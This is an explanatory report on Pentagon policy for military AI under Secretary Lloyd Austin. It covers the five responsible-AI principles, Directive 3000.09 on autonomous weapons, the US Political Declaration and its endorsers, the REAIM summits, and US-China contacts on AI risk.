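# Lloyd Austin's Pentagon and international norms for responsible military AI

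## What was the Pentagon's policy on military AI under Austin?

Lloyd Austin was the United States Secretary of Defense under President Joe Biden, from January 2021 to January 2025. Before that he spent 41 years in the Army, with three tours in Iraq and one in Afghanistan. The secretary heads the Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. The secretary's deputy runs much of the department's daily business, and under secretaries oversee fields such as policy, research and purchasing.

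During Austin's term, the Pentagon updated its own rules on military artificial intelligence (AI), and the US government asked other countries to accept a text modelled on them. A department's internal rules bind only its own people, and the department can change them without consulting other countries. A treaty legally binds every state that joins it. A non-binding international norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave. Governments declare their support for it in public, and a government that later ignores it risks its reputation but breaks no law.

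American officials preferred norms to a treaty. In the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, a clear majority of states wanted a binding agreement and the United States opposed one, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law. The talks work by consensus, so for years they produced little. The American alternative is called responsible AI, which means developing and using military AI under set principles, with testing and human accountability, rather than banning it. It became the basis of the Political Declaration, a non-binding US text that more than fifty states have endorsed.

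### What Austin said

Austin set out his position on 13 July 2021, at a conference of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created to advise it. Much of the speech was about China, whose leaders, he said, meant to dominate AI by 2030 and already talked of using it for surveillance, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. He said the United States would "compete to win" but would not "cut corners on safety, security or ethics", as Lopez reported in *Ethics Key to DoD AI Development* (2021). Austin denied that the department had to choose between results and responsibility.

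Austin also promised that the Pentagon would "immediately adjust, improve, or even disable any AI system" that did not behave as intended, according to Breaking Defense's *SecDef Austin Commits US To 'Responsible AI'* (2021). He said little about norms. The department was meeting several times a year with 15 allied and partner countries in the AI Partnership for Defense, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he expected the number to "mushroom".

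In the speech, Austin argued at least as much for buying AI as for restraining it. He said more than 600 AI projects were under way and announced plans to invest almost $1.5 billion in the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the department's main AI office. Losey (2021), in *Austin: AI Is Crucial for Military*, pointed out that the principles Austin cited contained no specific rules for weapons, and that senior officials had repeatedly refused to accept limits on AI decision-making, even over lethal action. Austin promised to switch off systems that malfunctioned, but that promise did not address which decisions the military would hand to a system that worked as designed.

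In December 2024, a few weeks before leaving office, Austin reviewed his four years at length in *Keynote Address by Secretary of Defense, Hon. Lloyd J. Austin III* (Austin, 2024). He mentioned AI once, in a list of major investments that also included cybersecurity and autonomous systems. He praised Replicator, a programme to field cheap autonomous systems quickly, but said nothing about responsible AI or the Political Declaration. His deputy, Kathleen Hicks, had reviewed the department's work on responsible AI two months earlier. According to the Joint Base San Antonio website, she listed the department's updated policies, toolkits and guardrails, and announced how many countries had endorsed the Declaration.

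### The principles, the memorandum and the strategy

"We have established core principles for responsible AI," Austin told the 2021 conference. The department had in fact adopted them on 21 February 2020, eleven months before he took office, when Mark Esper was secretary. There are five:

- Responsible: staff exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain answerable for how the department develops and uses AI.
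- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology and how people built it, with methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit.
- Reliable: each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and testing covers its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service.
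- Governable: engineers build systems so that people can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can shut down a system that shows unintended behavior.

Austin's promise to disable misbehaving systems was a plain-language version of the last principle.

Hicks reaffirmed all five principles in a memorandum of 26 May 2021, *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense*. The memorandum (Department of Defense, 2021) applies them to AI of any scale, in office work as well as in combat, and adds six "tenets" for implementing them. Five concern the department itself: oversight, the trust of the troops who use AI, risk management from design through purchase to service, the inclusion of responsible-AI demands in military requirements, and training. The remaining tenet calls for cooperation with allies and for the department "to advance global norms grounded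 in shared values". Austin used nearly the same phrase in his speech seven weeks later, which suggests that its passage on norms repeated existing written policy.

The memorandum also set up a working council and gave it 150 days, until late October 2021, to produce a final plan. The *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* came out in June 2022, about eight months late. It was meant to turn the tenets into actions with timelines and, where possible, measures of success. The principles are too general for an engineer to test a system against, and the department later told its research chief and its Chief Digital and AI Officer, whose office had absorbed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, to write "concrete, testable requirements" based on them.

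### Directive 3000.09 and an imagined weapon

That instruction is in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomy in weapon systems and the most detailed of these texts. The directive dates from 2012, and the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the old version on 25 January 2023. An official announcement, reprinted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive* (2023), attributed the revision to changes in technology, the department's structure and the security environment, and described the core as unchanged. The revision added the ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to advise weapons programmes, and the text grew from 15 pages to 24, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits in it.

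The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Suppose the Army wants a small armed drone that circles over a front line for an hour, recognizes a certain model of tank with an AI vision system, and attacks any it finds. That drone is autonomous, because a person has chosen only a class of targets, not the specific tanks to attack. If an operator instead chose a particular formation of tanks and the drone could attack only those, it would count as semi-autonomous and would not need the special review.

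Before formal development begins, and for most projects after the preliminary design review, the Army must get approval for the drone from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer. These officials check that the drone will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intends or, if it can't, will break off or ask for new instructions. They also check that the design takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets, and guards against tampering and hacking. They want a test plan, a plan for following the five principles, and a preliminary legal review.

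Testing then has to show that the drone works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, for instance by putting out decoys. Testers must also look for unanticipated behavior and confirm that the Army can reprogram the software quickly. Operators need controls that show what the drone is doing and how to activate and deactivate it.

The drone goes through a second senior review before the Army fields it. The under secretary for acquisition, who oversees purchasing, replaces the research chief in this review. The Army must now show results instead of plans: test data, trained operators, working safeguards, a completed legal review, and a system for detecting changes in field conditions. Approval covers only the drone as reviewed. If the Army later adapts it to hunt trucks or moves it from open desert to a city, it must repeat both reviews if the change is substantial.

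The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever a weapon uses force. The glossary does not define the phrase. It does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who must take part before each attack goes ahead, since the procedure exists to approve weapons that attack without one. In the case of the drone, the commander exercises this judgment mainly by deciding where and when to launch it, against what, and within which limits. The department also accepts some risk, since minimizing failures under the directive means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives".

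Several kinds of weapon skip the senior reviews, though ordinary testing and legal checks still apply:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- autonomous weapons under an operator's supervision that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack, provided they fire at objects such as missiles and not at people;
- supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects;
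- systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming them.

The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyber tools, mines or unarmed drones. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* observed that it does not mention nuclear weapons either. The Pentagon had addressed those in a separate 2022 commitment to keep a human in the loop.

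Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty, accepted that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having a process but judged it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal dangers. In 2019, the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review. Human Rights Watch reported that when campaigners asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official would not comment on individual systems. The procedure is public and quite exacting, but outsiders have had no way to see whether it has stopped or changed any weapon.

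### Who did the work

Hicks approved the 2023 directive, and her office issued the 2021 memorandum. She acted under Austin's authority, and he was accountable for the result, but neither document went out in his name. Hicks also spoke publicly about the subject more regularly than he did. In June 2021, a few weeks before Austin's speech, she told a department symposium that responsible AI was the foundation of trust in the technology, according to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Announces New Artificial Intelligence Initiative*.

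The directive came from the office of the under secretary for policy. Michael Horowitz ran that office's emerging capabilities policy office, where the armed services send their requests for senior review. He also worked on the international side. In June 2023, Clark reported in *DOD committed to ethical use of artificial intelligence*, Horowitz said it was no accident that NATO's AI principles resembled the Pentagon's. He added that officials were "now working to bring other countries on board" with the Political Declaration. The State Department issued the Declaration through its arms control bureau, and its diplomats led the search for endorsements. The White House was responsible for policy across the government, and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024.

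### What remained by late 2026

Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, changed course in a memorandum of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth redefined responsible AI to mean AI models without "ideological 'tuning'" and without suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. He gave the department 180 days, until early July, to start writing "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He also ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to align all existing AI guidance with the memorandum.

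Under Hegseth, the department's attitude to risk changed more than its vocabulary. According to Breaking Defense, Austin conceded in his 2021 speech that legal and ethical evaluations of new technology can take time, but he promised not to cut corners. Hegseth told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do quite what people intend. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for the testing that the "reliable" principle requires. Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI among the "blockers" Hegseth wanted gone. His own list is narrower, but it includes testing and certification where they slow fielding, and he created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law.

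Hegseth did not repeal the Austin-era rules by name. His memorandum does not mention Directive 3000.09 or the five principles, and it even orders the enforcement of another Pentagon memorandum from May 2021, on data sharing. The directive seems to have stayed in force. GlobalSpec's version history showed nothing newer than January 2023 in mid-2026, and in July 2026 Tan (2026) was still arguing for an update to the directive's definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. While the directive remains in force, the five principles still apply to weapons because it includes them in full. The 2021 memorandum and the 2022 strategy are less secure. A Department of the Air Force page still listed both in March 2026, but they are the sort of guidance that Hegseth told his AI office to realign. His memorandum does not make clear whether the Barrier Removal Board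 could also set aside a weapons review, which the directive allows only the deputy secretary to waive.

Meanwhile Hegseth has been reorganizing the offices that buy and field such weapons. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that he created a single manager for uncrewed systems in July 2026. In September he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed their adoption across the armed forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the command is due to begin work by October 2027. It needs authorization from Congress. Under the current directive, any new autonomous weapon outside the exceptions would still need both senior reviews before the command could field it, unless the deputy secretary waived them.

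## How did Pentagon rules become an international declaration, and who accepted it?

On 16 February 2023, three weeks after Hicks approved the new Directive 3000.09, the State Department published the first version of the Political Declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. The Dutch government organized the summit, with South Korea as co-host. Some 2,000 delegates came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told them that the United States approached military AI with "responsible speed", meaning that it had to pursue the benefits of AI while acting safely and respecting the law of war.

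The first version listed twelve "best practices". Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, described them as essentially restating principles from earlier American policy documents. No other government publicly endorsed them. Jenkins welcomed "any country that is interested in joining us", DefenseScoop reported, but by the autumn the State Department had not announced any endorsers.

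### The revision of November 2023

Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the Declaration. The revised text is dated 9 November. According to Depp, most of the changes came from haggling over individual words. States now promised "proactive" instead of "deliberate" steps against bias. The methods and data behind an AI system had to be transparent to defense staff as well as auditable. The training measure now mentioned automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without thinking.

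Depp considered all the changes improvements or very minor, except for the loss of a clause on nuclear weapons. That seems too generous. The February text, reproduced in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, called on states to design military AI so that they could deactivate a system that misbehaved. The November text, archived as AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), calls for "appropriate safeguards" and gives deactivation only as an example. It also dropped a suggestion that states consider these practices when exporting military AI.

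Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI* (2023) reported that the February version of the declaration included the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", the central requirement of Directive 3000.09. The November version kept only "appropriate care".

The list shrank from twelve items to ten. One of the two missing items, a promise to keep discussing the subject, moved to a closing section of commitments. Depp, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought it had been deleted. The other, on human control of nuclear weapons, was dropped entirely. Depp says this was because many signatories did not want to legitimize nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. If so, they objected to the clause because it dealt with nuclear weapons, not because it called for human control. Depp did not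 name the governments or say how he knew.

American policy on this point did not change. In January 2024, Horowitz, of the Pentagon's policy office, cited the department's 2022 commitment in CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* and invited all nuclear-armed states to make the same one.

### The ten measures

*The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a commentary by Steene and Jenks (2023), is the most detailed guide to the final text. Shawn Steene advised the Pentagon's policy office on autonomous weapons and helped develop the Declaration. Chris Jenks, a law professor who advised the Army's senior lawyer, did not help develop it. Steene and Jenks link four of the Declaration's ten measures, lettered A to J, to particular Pentagon documents. Several of the other measures closely resemble the department's five ethical principles.

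The measures apply to "military AI capabilities", which include weapons, software that helps commanders make decisions or combines intelligence reports, and systems for payroll, recruitment and promotion. Under measure A, states should ensure that their armed forces adopt the principles and put them into practice.

Under Measure B, states should take steps, such as legal reviews, to ensure that they use AI in line with their "respective" legal obligations, a word that allows for the different treaties each has joined. They should also consider how AI could help protect civilians. Steene and Jenks point to the Pentagon's Directive 2311.01, on its law of war programme, for other steps, such as training and reporting violations.

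Under measure C, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications". The commentary cites the two senior reviews in Directive 3000.09 as an example. Endorsing states do not have to copy these reviews, and they can decide which officials count as senior and which applications count as high-consequence. The measure does not cover how a system is used once it is in service, which Steene and Jenks assign to other measures.

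Steene and Jenks describe only Measure D, on bias, as based directly on a Pentagon text, the "equitable" principle. Under the measure, states should minimize "unintended" bias. The commentary explains "unintended" with the example of a promotion system. An army short of air defense officers or linguists might deliberately build in a preference for them, and the measure would not prevent this. Steene and Jenks defend the word "minimize" by arguing that no one can eliminate unintended bias completely.

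Measures E and G cover the people who work with AI. "Relevant" personnel should exercise appropriate care, and anyone who uses a system or approves its use should know enough about its limits to make sound judgments in context. Steene and Jenks take the meaning of appropriate care from the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for responsible AI, where it means considering and reducing risks from the start of a project while still developing AI at the pace the department needs.

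Measure F, on auditing, resembles the "traceable" principle. The auditors are a state's own relevant defense personnel, and Steene and Jenks state that the measure gives no auditing access to anyone outside that state's defense establishment. Parliaments, journalists and other endorsing governments therefore cannot use it to check whether a state is keeping its commitments.

Measures H and I, on defined uses and testing, follow the "reliable" principle closely. They add that states should monitor any system that keeps learning after deployment to make sure its critical safety features have not degraded. Measure J, the counterpart of the "governable" principle, covers safeguards against failure. One of the commentary's examples is equipment that reacts much faster than a person could to destroy a space rocket when it goes off course.

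The word "appropriate" appears throughout the Declaration, and Steene and Jenks take it to mean that testing and safeguards should be stricter when a failure would have worse consequences. But each state makes that assessment itself. Suppose two endorsing states buy the same program for recommending targets. One spends a year testing it against decoys and jamming, while the other tries it for two weeks on stored video. Both can describe their testing as "appropriate and rigorous", since the Declaration sets no minimum and has no inspectors.

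The ten measures are steps states "should" take. In the closing section, endorsers state that they "will" implement the measures, make their support public, and release "appropriate information" about what they have done. None of this is legally binding, and the published information was the main way outsiders could have judged progress.

### Who endorsed it, and what followed

The number of endorsers rose quickly after Harris's announcement, reaching 47 by mid-November 2023, according to Vergun (2023) in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*. Horowitz put it at 51, including the United States, in early January 2024, and it reached 54 by March. The latest public figure appears to be from late October 2024, when Hicks told a Pentagon forum that the total was close to 60, according to DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible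 AI’* (2024).

Depp noted that more than half the endorsers in March 2024 were European, but the group extended beyond US treaty allies. A November 2023 list from the U.S. State Department (2023) included Liberia, Libya, Malawi, Morocco and Singapore. Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel had not endorsed the Declaration. Norway and the Philippines, both US allies, were also missing in March 2024. Depp warned that talking only to governments that already agree merely records an existing norm. He argued that to change behavior, the United States needed support from states that would not otherwise follow the rules.

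Pentagon officials promoted the text alongside the diplomats. Sasha Baker, who then ran the department's policy office, said in November 2023 that it built on more than a decade of Pentagon work and created "a community for all states to exchange best practices". Horowitz described its contents as "good governance mechanisms" of the kind department policy already set out in detail. When his interviewer called the Declaration a collaboration between the Defense and State departments, he credited the whole US government.

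The State Department hosted the endorsing states' first plenary on 19 and 20 March 2024. According to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), 161 participants came from 60 countries, so at least six governments attended without having endorsed the text. Participants planned three working groups, with Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States as chairs.

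Steene and Jenks had expected a regular dialogue, but there is little sign that one continued after Biden left office in January 2025. In February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* referred to capacity-building "previously done" under the Declaration and proposed that the REAIM summits take over some of it. Horowitz had left the Pentagon by then. Public evidence of implementation is also thin, so it is hard to tell whether the Declaration changed what any military does.

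### The three REAIM summits

Each REAIM summit has produced its own non-binding document, separate from the Political Declaration and open to a different group of states.

| Summit | Document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 at the summit | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
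| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, later 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

*The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* gives 57 signatories for The Hague. A Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, gives more than 60, including China. A later Reuters report said China had signed neither of the first two documents, which seems to be a mistake about The Hague. The Dutch and South Korean organizers had not invited Russia. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not sign.

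The Call to Action was easy to accept because its signatories agreed to continue the discussion and invited states to write national strategies and principles. China could therefore sign it while recommending that governments address the subject through the United Nations, and without supporting the American text published at the same meeting. The summit also set up a Global Commission to draft recommendations.

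Speakers at the Seoul summit on 9 and 10 September 2024 included Radha Plumb, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Officer, who is pictured in Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military* (2024). The Netherlands, Singapore and Kenya, which were among the co-hosts, sent their defense ministers, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024). Ninety-six countries sent representatives, and about 60 governments endorsed the summit's Blueprint, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*.

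The Blueprint had more practical guidelines than the Call to Action, and it included a clause on human control of nuclear weapons, like the one removed from the Political Declaration ten months earlier. Only nine countries have or are presumed to have nuclear weapons, so most of the governments that accepted the clause had none. Evidently, not all non-nuclear states shared the reluctance that Depp described, or it had eased by then.

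The third summit, originally planned for the second half of 2025, took place in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 states attending, only 35 endorsed the outcome on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). By July, the list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) had grown to 45 states. It includes Norway, the Philippines and Pakistan, which had not joined the American declaration two years earlier. Horowitz and Kahn observed that the United States and China both sent much smaller delegations than they had to Seoul.

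Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a United Nations researcher who advised on the process, said some were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defense minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves more than their adversaries do. These accounts don't directly explain the American refusal. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, China's published position was that weapons should always remain under human control and that the United Nations should play its due role.

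The Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026) was more specific than the earlier documents. It invited states to keep audit trails, set up ways to report incidents, review AI-enabled weapons for legality, and appoint a responsible national official, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". Much of this would have been familiar to the Pentagon officials who wrote the American rules under Austin. The document has no nuclear clause, although the Global Commission had recommended a binding agreement on human control of nuclear decisions. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) found only two of the Commission's five core recommendations in the text. No fourth summit was announced before the meeting ended.

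### A treaty or flexible norms

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons saw the Political Declaration as a threat. An official at Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and accused the United States of trying to undermine the effort to negotiate a treaty.

Critics object to the Declaration mainly because a government can endorse it and still build a weapon that chooses and attacks people without further human involvement, as long as the government reviews, tests and supervises the weapon in ways it considers appropriate. In July 2023, António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, proposed a stricter approach. He called for a treaty by 2026 that would ban lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot be used in compliance with the law of war, and would regulate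 all other autonomous weapons. A weapon covered by the ban would be illegal however well it performed in tests.

American officials answered that the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, and that states mainly need guidance on how to follow it. In May 2023 the United States and six other countries proposed draft articles based on that view at the United Nations talks, but the participating states did not adopt them. The treaty talks deal only with autonomous weapons, while the Declaration also covers decision aids and intelligence software, which can contribute to civilian deaths without being weapons.

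Horowitz argued that militaries have a self-interest in good testing and oversight because an unsafe or unpredictable weapon does not work. He and Kahn later added that negotiations focused on restrictions risk losing touch with forces already using AI in Ukraine and Gaza. The argument from self-interest is persuasive for testing, where improving safety usually improves military effectiveness too. It is weaker where a limit would deprive a military of some advantage, as with a ban on a weapon that works well, and treaty supporters care most about those cases.

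The Declaration gained 47 endorsers within nine months of its launch, while governments at the United Nations have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on a definition. The two approaches are less opposed than the campaigners' criticism suggests. Austria chaired one of the Declaration's working groups and has also sponsored the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that 42 states declared themselves ready in September 2025 to negotiate a new instrument, without specifying whether it should be binding. At least a dozen of those states had endorsed the Declaration.

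The United States has since moved away from both approaches. It voted for the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons but against its successor in December 2025, which passed by 164 votes to 6. Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration partly explains the reversal. On the same day, the United States also opposed a resolution on military AI in general, which passed by 167 votes to 5 and did little more than arrange three days of informal discussion in Geneva. Those talks were quite close to the dialogue the Biden administration had promoted.

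Supporters of a treaty can cite this as the weakness of political commitments, which a new government can abandon without breaking any law. But a treaty would have bound the United States only if it had joined, and the Biden administration opposed one as well. The expert group that has led the United Nations talks since 2017 had a mandate only until the end of 2026, and its member states were due to decide the next step at a review conference that November.

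## Did Austin's talks with China deal with AI risk?

China never endorsed the Political Declaration, so the United States had to seek any closer understanding with it on military AI through direct talks. Austin had two substantial conversations in 2024 with Admiral Dong Jun, China's defense minister: a video call on 16 April and a meeting in Singapore on 31 May. Nothing in the published accounts indicates that either man brought up AI.

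The Pentagon issued a readout, a short official summary, of each conversation, and neither mentions AI. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Readout of Secretary of Defense Lloyd J. Austin III's Call*, Austin spoke in April about Taiwan, freedom of navigation in the South China Sea, the war in Ukraine and North Korea. He also wanted more regular calls and meetings between the two countries' defense officials and commanders. The department's *Readout of Secretary of Defense Lloyd J. Austin III's Meeting* lists much the same topics for the Singapore meeting and adds plans for a working group on crisis communications.

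The Chinese accounts don't mention AI risk either. *Dong talks with Austin* (Jiang, 2024) summarizes the defense ministry's release on the April call, in which Dong dwelt on Taiwan and the South China Sea. The release ended with "other issues of mutual concern", which could cover almost anything. After the Singapore meeting, the ministry's spokesman, Wu Qian, listed relations between the two countries and their militaries, Taiwan, the South China Sea, Ukraine and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, according to *Chinese, US defense chiefs hold first in-person meeting since 2022* (Global Times, 2024).

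Austin defended the talks the next day in a speech to the Shangri-La Dialogue, the annual defense conference in Singapore. "Dialogue is not a reward, it is a necessity," he said (Radio Free Asia, *US defense chief seeks to reassure Asia-Pacific partners*, 2024). He argued in general terms that talking helps avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation.

AI was probably not a substantial item in either conversation, though a passing remark is possible. Governments choose what goes into a readout, so an omission does not prove that a subject never came up. After the Singapore meeting, American officials told reporters that Austin had raised China's nuclear, space and cyber capabilities, which appear in neither the Pentagon's readout nor Wu's list. An exchange about AI could also have gone unreported, but only if both governments and those American officials all left it out. Washington had no obvious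 reason to hide one, since it had publicized separate AI talks with China two weeks earlier.

### What Austin raised in Singapore

A senior defense official who attended the 75-minute meeting gave the fullest American account of the nuclear, space and cyber discussion. Austin told Dong that China's growing capabilities in all three fields concerned the United States, the official said in *Austin Emphasizes Open Lines of Communication Between U.S., China Militaries* (Vergun, 2024). Another official complained to reporters that it had "continuously been a challenge to engage on those issues", according to Federal Times.

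American diplomats had the same difficulty. At arms control talks in Washington in November 2023, the first in nearly five years, they proposed a crisis hotline, notifications of missile launches, and measures to keep the two countries' space activities from interfering with each other. The Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* reported that Jenkins, of the State Department, told a Senate committee in May 2024 that China had declined a second meeting and had given no substantive answer. None of the proposals mentioned AI, but China's silence still mattered for AI. A hotline or a launch notice helps one side find out what a sudden event means before it reacts, and the two militaries would need the same kind of help if an AI system malfunctioned.

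### From the 2022 cut-off to the refusal in Laos

China broke off most military contact with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Austin still met Wei Fenghe, then China's defense minister, in Cambodia that November. But in June 2023 Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, refused to hold a meeting with Austin at the Shangri-La Dialogue and only shook his hand at dinner. "The right time to talk is now," Austin told the conference, according to Army Times' *Austin seeks meeting with China, says 'right time to talk is now'* (2023).

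Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping restored contact when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. They also agreed to start talks on AI and to work against the trade in chemicals used to make fentanyl, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). Austin had asked for talks for months, but the channel reopened only after the two presidents agreed to it.

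The two countries' top generals spoke by video on 21 December 2023. On 8 and 9 January 2024, Michael Chase, the Pentagon official responsible for China, hosted a Chinese delegation for the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, an annual meeting of defense officials below the level of minister. It was the first formal in-person meeting between the two militaries since January 2020, according to *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications* (Kuramitsu, 2024). The officials discussed Ukraine, North Korea and the South China Sea, among other subjects. Officers met in Hawaii in early April to discuss safety at sea, and Austin's call with Dong followed two weeks later.

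The presidents had also agreed at Woodside to calls between regional commanders. Almost ten months later, on 9 September 2024, Admiral Samuel Paparo of US Indo-Pacific Command held the first with General Wu Yanan, whose Southern Theater Command covers the South China Sea. Chase went to Beijing for another round of policy talks on 14 and 15 September. He discussed the Philippines, Taiwan, Russia and North Korea, and welcomed the contacts since January, but the U.S. Department of Defense's *Readout of September 2024 U.S.-PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2024) does not mention AI.

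Austin hoped to see Dong again at a meeting of Asian defense ministers in Laos on 20 November 2024, days after Biden and Xi had met in Peru and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Dong refused. China cited a sale of missile and radar systems to Taiwan, worth about $2 billion, which the United States had approved in October, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD leaders link up with counterparts in Asia* (2024). Austin called the decision "a setback for the whole region".

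American officials did not accept the arms sale as the whole explanation. They told DefenseScoop that Beijing habitually suspended and resumed military contact for political reasons, and suggested that corruption cases had made Chinese leaders wary of showing weakness. In CGTN's *U.S. responsible for failure of the China-U.S. defense ministers' meeting* (2024), Wu blamed the United States entirely, saying Washington could not undermine China's interests over Taiwan and then deal with its military "as if nothing is wrong". Austin saw military contact as a safety measure that the two countries needed most when they were quarrelling, while Beijing saw it as part of the wider relationship and could withhold meetings in protest.

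### The AI talks in Geneva

Diplomats and White House staff handled the AI talks agreed at Woodside. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, agreed in Beijing in April 2024 to hold the first round. It took place in Geneva on 14 May, seventeen days before Austin met Dong in Singapore.

Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council staff and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) announced in advance that the delegation would include officials from the White House, State and Commerce. After the meeting, the White House again named those three and not the Pentagon. The Chinese side came from the foreign, science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs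 office. The Chinese foreign ministry's readout, translated by Geopolitechs, gives a matching list that includes no defense body.

There seems to be no report that defense officials attended without being listed. The National Security Council coordinates defense policy as well as diplomacy, so its staff could have raised military uses of AI, but neither government's account mentions them. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the United Nations to lead on global rules. American officials had said beforehand that their policies were not up for negotiation, according to Martina and Hunnicutt's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, and the meeting ended without an agreement.

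RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) nevertheless described the meeting as an important precedent and suggested human control of nuclear weapons as a subject for later rounds. No later round took place under Biden. According to AI Safety in China's *China, US launch AI dialogue*, the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again before they agreed to restart talks in 2026.

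Chinese experts did hear about the Pentagon's experience with military AI through an unofficial channel. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined a dialogue between non-governmental American and Chinese specialists in Thailand in May 2024. He said such meetings allow discussions that governments might not be able to hold officially (Vincent, 2024, *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*). Shanahan could describe the Pentagon's approach to the technology but could not make commitments on its behalf.

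### How a military channel could help with an AI accident

The military channel could reduce AI risk even if nobody used it to discuss AI. Suppose an autonomous US Navy vessel surveying the South China Sea leaves its planned route and speeds towards two Chinese frigates. It has no crew to answer the radio. The Chinese captain has a few minutes to decide whether the Americans are testing his defenses or the vessel is out of control. The software may have mistaken the frigates for something else, or someone may be jamming the vessel's navigation.

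The American commanders may not know either. They have to check the vessel's orders, find out whether it still receives commands, and try to stop it. The Pentagon's principles would help, since commanders can find the cause sooner if the system is "traceable" and keeps good records, and can shut it down if it is "governable". They then need to tell the Chinese side that nobody ordered the maneuver and that operators are trying to stop the vessel, and ask the frigates to keep clear.

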